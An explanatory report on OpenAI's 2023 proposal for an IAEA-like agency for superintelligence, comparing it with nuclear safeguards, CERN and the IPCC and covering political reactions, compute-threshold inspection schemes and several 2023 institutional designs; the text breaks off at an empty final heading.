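# OpenAI's 2023 "Governance of superintelligence" post and the proposals for an IAEA, CERN or IPCC for AI

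## What the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC do, and the first calls for AI versions

"An IAEA for AI", "a CERN for AI" and "an IPCC for AI" are shorthand for international bodies that scientists, politicians and company heads have proposed for advanced artificial intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells governments what published research shows about the climate. The best-known proposal came on 22 May 2023, when three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like an IAEA. People had already been making these comparisons, loosely, for weeks.

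### The IAEA

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody uses that technology to make bombs. Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025) describes both jobs, using Iran as the example.

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. According to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, inspections in the 1950s were a condition of particular deals. A country that received material or technology under a scheme such as the US Atoms for Peace programme had to accept checks that it stayed in peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which took effect in 1970, later required every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. So the IAEA was thirteen years old before it had most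 of its inspection mandate. That mandate rests on a promise the states had already made not to build nuclear weapons, and anyone who wants an IAEA for AI has to say what the equivalent promise would be.

A state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has, how much, where, and for what purpose. Inspectors check that declaration in an "ad hoc" inspection, then return for routine inspections, some scheduled and some unannounced. According to the IAEA's overview of the system, they compare the plant's books with the accounts the state submitted, verify the stock of material, take environmental samples, and fit tamper-proof seals and cameras for monitoring between visits. They also revisit the building, from construction through decommissioning, to confirm that nobody has altered it in a way that would allow unreported work. Routine access covers only the "strategic points" through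 which the agency expects material to flow. If the state's explanations leave gaps, the agency can call for a special inspection.

Analysts at headquarters compare the results with everything else they know about the state, and once a year the agency draws a formal conclusion about whether the state has kept its commitments, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. In mid-2010 the IAEA had about 245 inspectors, who went on some 2,000 missions a year to more than 1,100 facilities.

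The IAEA cannot punish a state that breaks its agreement. Its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, can report the breach to the UN Security Council, a step that the US Department of Energy (2021) describes as an alert to a possible undeclared weapons programme. The Council then decides whether to respond with diplomatic pressure, sanctions or more talks. NTI lists Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria among the countries that the Board has reported, and North Korea still went on to test nuclear weapons.

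Material accounting works because nuclear material can be weighed. The IAEA measures amounts against a "significant quantity", which the IAEA glossary text hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The figures differ from critical masses because they allow for losses in processing, and they help set the goal for inspections. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, quotes the common reading of the term as roughly enough material for one Nagasaki-type bomb.

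Critics dispute even this number. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be reduced by a factor of about eight, which would put the plutonium figure at around 1 kg. Both sides agree that the amount of material, in kilograms, is the right thing to measure.

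Checking a state's declarations does not reveal what the state has left out of them. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been running a hidden weapons programme. This and similar discoveries led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a separate legal document that a state accepts on top of its safeguards agreement. It lets inspectors look for undeclared activity as well as verify declared stocks. The IAEA gains access to every part of the fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and to any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two. States must also report on their fuel-cycle research and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment.

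Another limit of the IAEA system is that its full safeguards fall on countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) open only selected facilities, by voluntary offer, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only specified items. The leading AI developers are in the US and China, so an AI agency that copied this arrangement exactly would place the fewest demands on the two countries that matter most.

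### CERN and the IPCC

European governments set up CERN in 1954 under the umbrella of UNESCO. Chatham House, the London policy institute, counts 23 member states, which fund it with public money. Particle physics needs machines too expensive for one country, above all the Large Hadron Collider, so the members share the cost and let scientists from many countries use them. CERN has mostly kept to fundamental science rather than technical standards, and it has no authority over other laboratories. A CERN for AI would have to compete from the start with several companies building larger systems for profit, which CERN has never had to do.

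Despite these limits, some people treated CERN as a kind of regulator. In the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Durbin called it "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose". *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, grouped a CERN for AI with an IAEA for AI as ways to coordinate policy or regulation. People who call for a CERN for AI may therefore want a shared computer, a safety laboratory or an inspectorate.

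The IPCC assesses published climate research. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, both UN bodies, created it in 1988. It does no inspecting, building or climate research of its own. Scientists from many countries, mostly unpaid, read the literature and write long assessments of what it shows and how certain the findings are. Experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, while the scientists who wrote the underlying chapters make sure the summary stays true to them. The panel gets its influence from this approval, because governments find it hard to dismiss a sentence they have approved. The process also makes the language cautious and the reports slow. A full round takes five to seven years, while an AI model can be out of date in months.

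### The calls of March and April 2023

The idea of a CERN for AI was several years old by then. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, first raised it publicly at a UN-backed summit in Geneva in 2017. Interest revived in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in March 2023. An open letter that month asked AI laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and the proposals that followed were partly responses to the letter.

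LAION, a German non-profit that builds open AI datasets, disagreed with the letter. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, dated 29 March, called on the EU, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build a public supercomputing centre on the scale of CERN. Democratically elected institutions would oversee the centre, which would have at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. Its staff would train models of GPT-4's class and publish them as open source, and researchers could see the training data. They argued that during a pause, companies and states would carry on in secret while public researchers lost the means to check their work. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, told Sifted, a European technology news site, that legislating to slow AI down was "a lost battle".

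The petition also asked for safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, for high-risk work. This request fits poorly with the rest of the petition, because a laboratory that publishes its strongest models has little left to contain. Schuhmann and colleagues also did not say who would decide which work belonged in the secure laboratories. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) shows 3,627 signatures and lists the petition as unsuccessful. By comparison, the pause letter had about 27,000 signatures by mid-May, by Marcus's count.

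In mid-April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual *State of AI Report*, published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth feared that the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could end in "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He wanted companies to cooperate instead of competing, put more money into alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and accept some form of government oversight. Like LAION, he thought that a few companies should not settle the matter alone, but he wanted to slow private AI development rather than speed up public efforts.

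In an essay in *The Economist*, also from April, Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, called for the immediate creation of a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". Its central sentence, which Marcus quotes in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, gives the agency the task of finding "governance and technical solutions" with the support of governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academia. The IAEA, with its audits and inspections, was one model for it. But unlike the IAEA, whose members are states, the agency would be a non-profit that needs the companies' buy-in. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* reported the proposal alongside a similar appeal that spring from the head of Google.

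*An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, from the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, criticized the essay and warned of a government that could watch how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. The essay's central sentence doesn't grant these or any other powers, so critics could assume the worst while supporters assumed it meant an inspectorate.

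### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

A month later the idea reached the US Congress, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee with Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Marcus later recalled that just before the session Altman had privately told him that he supported an international agency. Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, but did not expect him to.

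In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Marcus was the first to raise the subject, calling for "something like CERN" that would work on AI safety instead of high-energy physics. Durbin was sceptical. He said that government had been part of nuclear research from the start, whereas AI came from companies and had no natural borders, and he asked how an international body would get the authority to regulate everyone fairly. Marcus said that this was probably above his pay grade, but he gave a reason for companies to cooperate: without common rules, they might have to train a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries.

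Altman then asked to speak. He said he knew the idea sounded naive, but "We've done it before with the IAEA." He thought it was workable because of the AI chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors, and the power the US holds over the companies concerned. Washington could use these to set standards that other countries would need to join. This leverage over a scarce input differs from the IAEA's model, in which inspectors enter a country because its government signed an agreement to let them in. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him on China, Altman moved further from that model, saying that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as some set of controls had global effect.

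Altman was more definite about domestic rules. He wanted a new US agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence. He also wanted safety tests and independent audits. Graham's model for the agency was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides who may build a nuclear plant in the US. The IAEA verifies what states have declared and does not license power plants. "Nuclear-style regulation" therefore referred to two separate functions in the same hearing, and Altman endorsed both.

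Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold for a licence would fall. Altman said the easiest measure would be compute, the computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold might have to come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and suggested models that can manipulate a person's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Neither threshold is much like the IAEA's "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms. That amount will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, while the compute needed for a given ability keeps shrinking. A capability can't be weighed, so someone has to test the model for it.

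Senator Chris Coons brought up the third institution, the IPCC. He said it had at least given the world a scientific baseline on climate change, so that governments could argue about strategy from a common understanding of the facts. He asked Marcus which body could convene something similar for AI. Marcus mentioned the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but said he was not qualified to pick the right model, and nobody took the suggestion further that day.

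Much of the resistance was to agencies in general. Montgomery thought existing regulators could do the work if they had the resources. Marcus himself warned of regulatory capture, in which rules are so burdensome that only the big companies can comply. Senator Josh Hawley thought most agencies were captured and preferred to let injured people sue. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and he named the IAEA among his examples. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them."

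## What OpenAI proposed on 22 May 2023, and how it was received

### The post

Six days after the Senate hearing, Altman set out the idea more fully in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post of about 800 words written with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

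"Governance of superintelligence" called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. "Conceivable" is a weak claim, and the systems described are closer to AGI than to something dramatically beyond it. The post gave no date for superintelligence itself. It argued that because such systems might threaten humanity's existence, people could not simply react to problems as they arose. It named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as other technologies of this kind.

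The first proposal in "Governance of superintelligence" was for the leading projects to coordinate, in one of two ways. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) grows each year, with a new organization to back the agreement. The joint project resembles a CERN for AI, though the post didn't call it that, and it might have absorbed OpenAI. A yearly limit only works if everyone measures capability in the same way, and the post suggested no measure.

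In the post's best-known passage, OpenAI wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, limit how widely they were deployed, and set security requirements. The power to restrict deployment goes well beyond the IAEA's safeguards and is closer to that of a national licensing body. OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make the scheme practical. It also wanted the agency to stick to existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

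OpenAI expected the agency to come last. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then implement them. With nuclear safeguards, by contrast, governments committed first and plant operators had to follow.

"Governance of superintelligence" also said that the world needs the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, and called this an open research question. This is a bigger problem for the proposed agency than the post suggests, because inspectors couldn't test a superintelligence against a safety standard that nobody knew how to write.

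Under the proposal, companies and open-source projects could build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI judged the risks of the systems of 2023 to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying the same standards to them would draw attention away from the dangerous ones.

They wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, with people around the world deciding democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI. Within those limits, individual users would have a lot of control. They admitted they did not know how to design such a process but planned to experiment. At an event in San Francisco around the same time, Brockman mentioned Wikipedia as an inspiration, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

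"Governance of superintelligence" ends with two reasons for building the technology at all. OpenAI expected it to lead to a much better world, with gains in education, creative work and economic growth. It also thought that trying to stop the technology would be risky and difficult, because the rewards are huge, the cost falls every year and more and more groups are working on it. Stopping it would take something like "a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The post doesn't address the fact that falling costs and a growing number of developers would make an inspectorate's job just as hard, since it would have to find every project above its threshold.

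OpenAI also left out most of the details needed to set up the institution. The post gives no number for the threshold and does not settle whether to measure capability or compute. It names no member states and does not mention China. OpenAI did not say what treaty or law would give inspectors the right to enter a company's data centre, or what would happen to a developer who refused.

### The political response

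Altman repeated the proposal as he toured world capitals over the following weeks. In Abu Dhabi on 6 June, he cited the IAEA as an example of the world putting guard rails around a very dangerous technology, according to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). Like the post, he distinguished present systems from future ones, saying AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". The head of a local AI company told the same audience that the United Arab Emirates would be central to regulating AI globally.

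Britain wanted that role too. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* reported that Sunak, then prime minister, talked to Altman about global AI regulation shortly before flying to Washington to see President Biden. Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* lists three parts to Sunak's plan: an AI summit in London that autumn, a global watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under the auspices of CERN. According to the South African broadcaster eNCA, Sunak was pitching London as the regulator's base. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor, thought that both the IAEA and CERN models fitted Sunak's plans and that "western governments" should back the research, according to Information Age. An inspectorate with that backing would have had no obvious way to gain access to China.

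The public version, in Sunak's (2023) *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, was more modest. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, but mentioned neither the IAEA nor CERN. He announced the summit, pointed to £100 million for a British taskforce of AI experts, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. That promise resembles the voluntary first step in OpenAI's post.

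António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed the idea the same day. He told reporters that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one (Global News, *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief*, 2023). He could appoint advisers himself, and he planned to name a scientific advisory board within days and to start work on a high-level advisory body on AI by the end of the year. He argued for action partly because the loudest warnings about generative AI came from the people who had designed it (Guterres, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023).

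### The charge of self-interest

Others heard the developers' alarm as a sales technique or a way to put off regulation, and Altman's comments on EU law soon gave them an example to cite. The post had asked for international inspection of systems that did not exist. Two days later, on 24 May, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act, which covered systems it was already selling, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. TIME reported that he objected to the draft's "high risk" category, which might have imposed extra safety requirements on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail, according to Malay Mail (2023). DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that by 26 May Altman was saying OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

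The stronger evidence came a month later from documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had sent EU officials a seven-page paper in September 2022. The company argued there that GPT-3, the model family behind ChatGPT, was not itself a high-risk system, even if people could use it for high-risk purposes. It asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to choose from.

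The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment. It put large general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties, an approach OpenAI told TIME it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, read the paper as a request to let the company regulate itself. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so the outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

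OpenAI's spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for the paper and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The post offers a more substantial defence, that rules should match risks. If GPT-4 is about as risky as other internet technologies, licences for everything like it would burden small developers and use up regulators' attention. Someone can sincerely believe that and also believe that superintelligence needs inspectors. OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the post, so the documents do not show that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an agency to deflect the AI Act.

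They do show the company working to loosen a binding rule on its existing products, while the post asked for a rule that would bind nobody until an unspecified date. The post could have answered the charge by naming a threshold that OpenAI's next model would cross. Without a number, a company can support the agency for years while each of its new products falls just short of the threshold.

A milder form of the objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Yasmin Afina, of the UN's disarmament research institute, and Patricia Lewis, a former research director at Chatham House, thought talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms already happening, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), they did not dismiss the larger fears but wanted governments to address them step by step as evidence came in.

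### Whether AI is enough like nuclear material

Afina and Lewis argued, mainly on technical grounds, that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is software with uses everywhere, and open-source release makes it even harder to contain. They preferred staged product launches with audits, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's approach, and an international body closer to the IPCC.

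Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023) that states built the nuclear safeguards system because they agreed about the threat. He wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to the destruction of the world, and that states would not act together until they agreed on what the danger was. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also pointed to the dominance of private companies in AI.

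Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, criticized the idea for the opposite reason in an op-ed that June. If the alarmists were right about AI and tried to fix it with an IAEA-style solution, he wrote, "then we're already doomed". The IAEA can still be worth having after failing to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but one such failure would defeat the purpose of an agency meant to prevent human extinction. Afina and Lewis, by contrast, called the IAEA's safeguarding extraordinarily successful, though they too thought a copy of the agency would not suit AI.

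That summer, an essay from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, listed Marcus, Altman and the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury as supporters of a body like the IAEA. Most of the opponents it named were people who knew nuclear policy. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argued that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

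The main reply to the technical objection was already in print when OpenAI published its post. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned this into a design for an inspection system; the title refers to a language model called Chinchilla. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed controls at three points:

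- On the chip, built-in software would save a copy of part of the model at random moments, along with a short digital fingerprint of it.
- In the data centre, the developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would check that this record really leads to the fingerprints on the chips, and then whether the run broke any rule.
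- In the supply chain, governments would track every chip from the few factories that make them, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips in person to check that the owner still had them and had not tampered with the logging. Shavit estimated the staff needed to catch a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, inspectors would need to carry out about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

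Shavit acknowledged the gaps. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which the logging software could not reliably distinguish from AI work. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, anyone can copy it undetected and run it on consumer hardware.

This partly answers Afina and Lewis, because inspectors could watch a model being made, though they could not track where it went afterwards. It does not address Stewart's point, since governments would still need a reason to let the inspectors in. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, likewise found that researchers who doubted that anyone could monitor software often turned to chips as the nearest thing to uranium. Several also noted limits to the comparison, since hidden chips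 are harder to find because they are not radioactive, and a leaked model has no nuclear equivalent.

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, still defended the nuclear analogy. She argued that it gives researchers a vocabulary for great-power rivalry, helps them see what will not work, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but weaker reasons to found an agency, as OpenAI had proposed.

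### Testing a compute threshold

OpenAI gave no number, so this report uses 10^26 arithmetic operations as an example. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a US executive order later used this figure for reporting requirements, which Washington has since revoked, and the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations.

Shavit puts the H100's peak speed at about 10^15 operations per second. Real training runs lose much of that. At an assumed 40% of the peak, each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations needs 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips. If we assume that each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 40 MW.

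A company can't easily hide that, because its chip and electricity suppliers would both know about the site. This supports OpenAI's hope that tracking compute and energy could work. But a permitted run looks the same from outside as a forbidden one, so inspectors need Shavit's logs to know what the chips were doing.

Inspectors would not need to check many chips. Only logs saved after the run crosses the threshold count as evidence, so suppose the developer continues for another hundred days. In a world with ten million chips, the run uses 0.29% of them. At Shavit's rate of one saved copy every ten days, about 95% of those chips hold evidence a month after the run crosses the threshold. The chance that *n* random inspections all miss is then (1 − 0.0029 × 0.95)^*n*, which falls to 10% at about 840 inspections, a number one inspector could complete in a year.

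All this assumes that the dangerous run stays at 10^26 operations. The authority would care about a level of danger, and the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of three times a year, at which a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about six times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of published estimates from 3 to 60 times. Here is what those rates do to the 29,000-chip run, with the chips themselves no faster:

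| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Power after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (low end in Barnett) | 9,600 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 4,800 | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 60 times (high end in Barnett) | 480 | 8 | 11 kW |

The table probably overstates how quickly small clusters become dangerous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more when a developer has more compute, so a secret project with 800 chips would benefit less from them than one with 30,000.

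Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. One way is fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Developers can also give a model tools and memory so that it works as an agent, or let it reason for longer or try many answers each time someone uses it. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might then take only 10^24, or about 290 chips and 0.4 MW in the example above. The developer still pays for the extra computing when people use the model, but neither the EU's threshold nor the old American one counts it.

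Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives two reasons for some reassurance. Dangerous results may still need a large cluster if they require very long reasoning, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few big data centres. But a model that took 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. To keep a threshold effective, Barnett proposes that governments move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, lower the limit as methods improve, and restrict research that helps people stay below it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed their threshold so that smaller companies and open-source projects would be left alone. Within a few years, inspectors might have to visit those projects too, or governments would have to restrict what AI researchers work on.

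## The designs that researchers and think tanks published in 2023

OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA but left most of the design to others. Several groups published designs between July and October 2023. Some kept OpenAI's idea of inspections, while others thought that aviation, particle physics or climate science offered a better model than nuclear safeguards.

### Four bodies instead of one

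In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight jobs that might need doing internationally, from safety research to controlling the supply of AI chips, and grouped them under four possible bodies.

Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind. One of them, Lewis Ho, introduced the paper on the company's website in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (2023). Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was a contractor there. The academics included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Robert Trager of Oxford, who published a rival design a month later.

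The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed would be an IPCC for AI, with experts assessing the technology's opportunities and risks. It would have far less research to assess than the IPCC, whose assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Ho and colleagues also worried about politics, because a panel with members from around the world would have more legitimacy but might agree on very little about such an unsettled subject.

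The Advanced AI Governance Organization comes closest to OpenAI's proposal. It would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. Countries might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or auditors might examine each country's regulation, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. The most intrusive option would send inspectors to large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA sends them to nuclear plants. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as the checks became more intrusive. They also doubted that standards could keep up with the technology, or that countries would join without some reward. They saw no easy way to decide which systems to cover, since a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

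A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and get it to countries that the market serves badly. It could be modelled on Gavi, the partnership of governments and companies that supplies vaccines to poor countries, or on the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. Offering access could also persuade governments to accept the Governance Organization's rules. But many poor countries lack the education and infrastructure to make much use of AI, so access alone might achieve little. Using the Collaborative for defence, for example to repair security holes in power grids, raises a worse problem, because a system good enough for that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands and the Collaborative exists to share its technology.

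Finally, an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together on the scale of CERN or ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. Companies might refuse to let the project study their models, for fear of theft. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where the dangerous systems are. Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments for the researchers and noted that some research on models' internals can use older, less sensitive models.

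The paper does not recommend any of the four, so it is more useful as a list of problems than as a plan. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which employed some of the authors, could have helped with one of the problems by offering a safety project access to their models, as they had just promised the British government.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) developed one of these ideas in detail. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Another was Anka Reuel, who with Gary Marcus had called for an International Agency for AI that spring.

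They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. To earn a certificate, a country would need adequate rules and the capacity to enforce them. In one version it would license three things:

- any model whose training takes more than, for example, 10^24 operations;
- any company that trains models above a certain amount of compute;
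- any data centre with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips.

These example figures leave a gap. A data centre with 900 H100s, each performing the 4×10^14 useful operations per second assumed earlier, could pass 10^24 operations in about 32 days. The developer would need a licence, but the data centre would not, so it would have no duty to report the run. Governments could close the gap by lowering the limit on chips, but they would then have to license many more data centres.

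Member countries would handle enforcement through their own trade laws, because the IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. They would ban imports of products that have AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and ban exports of advanced chips and other AI inputs to any uncertified country.

Suppose that a middle-income country with a good software industry and no chip factories declines to join. Members can penalise it through trade, without sending in inspectors or winning a vote in the UN Security Council. Its software companies lose their customers in every member country. They also lose customers elsewhere, because a foreign manufacturer that builds their AI into its product can no longer sell the product to members. The country's data centres can't buy new chips from members. A friendly neighbour that kept trading with the country would risk its own certificate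 under the stricter version of the scheme, which makes enforcing the trade rules a condition of certification.

The country can keep using the AI it already has, along with any open model its engineers can download. It can also reverse its decision fairly easily. If it can't afford a regulator of its own, the IAIO would monitor its companies as a service, but the government would still have to impose any penalties.

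If the country were the United States or China, other members would have to choose between a huge market and their certificates, and many would choose the market. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement. But *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, suggested starting with just a few major players, whose trade rules would then push others to join.

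Aviation already works in much this way. ICAO audits how well each government oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results, but it can't ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from American airports if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related rules. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments, and ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that falls short. Pressure to comply spreads further than in aviation, because even a ship from a compliant country may face inspections and delays after dealing with a non-compliant port. The IAIO's supply-chain rule would have a similar effect.

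But AI is harder to stop at a border than a plane or a ship, which an official can turn away on arrival. AI crosses borders as a file, and a car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other car. Trager and colleagues admitted that export controls would have to adapt to deal with software. Forestry may be a better comparison than aviation. Legal and illegal timber look the same, so certifiers follow the wood from owner to owner.

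As evidence that such schemes work, they noted that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly in those 75 years, so it is hard to say how much of the gain in safety is due to ICAO.

Certifying countries also helps to protect secrets, because American regulators would inspect American laboratories and the IAIO would check only the regulators. This removes one reason for the US and China to refuse, but setting the standards could still expose secrets. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the threshold for a licence ought to fall tenfold, and the company's government might not want to tell an international body why. Trager and colleagues suggested that the IAIO could accept a recommended standard without the technical explanation,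 much as the IAEA handles intelligence from its members, but rival countries may not accept a limit whose reasons they can't check.

The IAIO would also exclude AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes. This was a reasonable starting point in 2023, because private companies were building nearly all the leading models. But a government could exempt its most dangerous project by running the project itself.

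### Three kinds of CERN for AI

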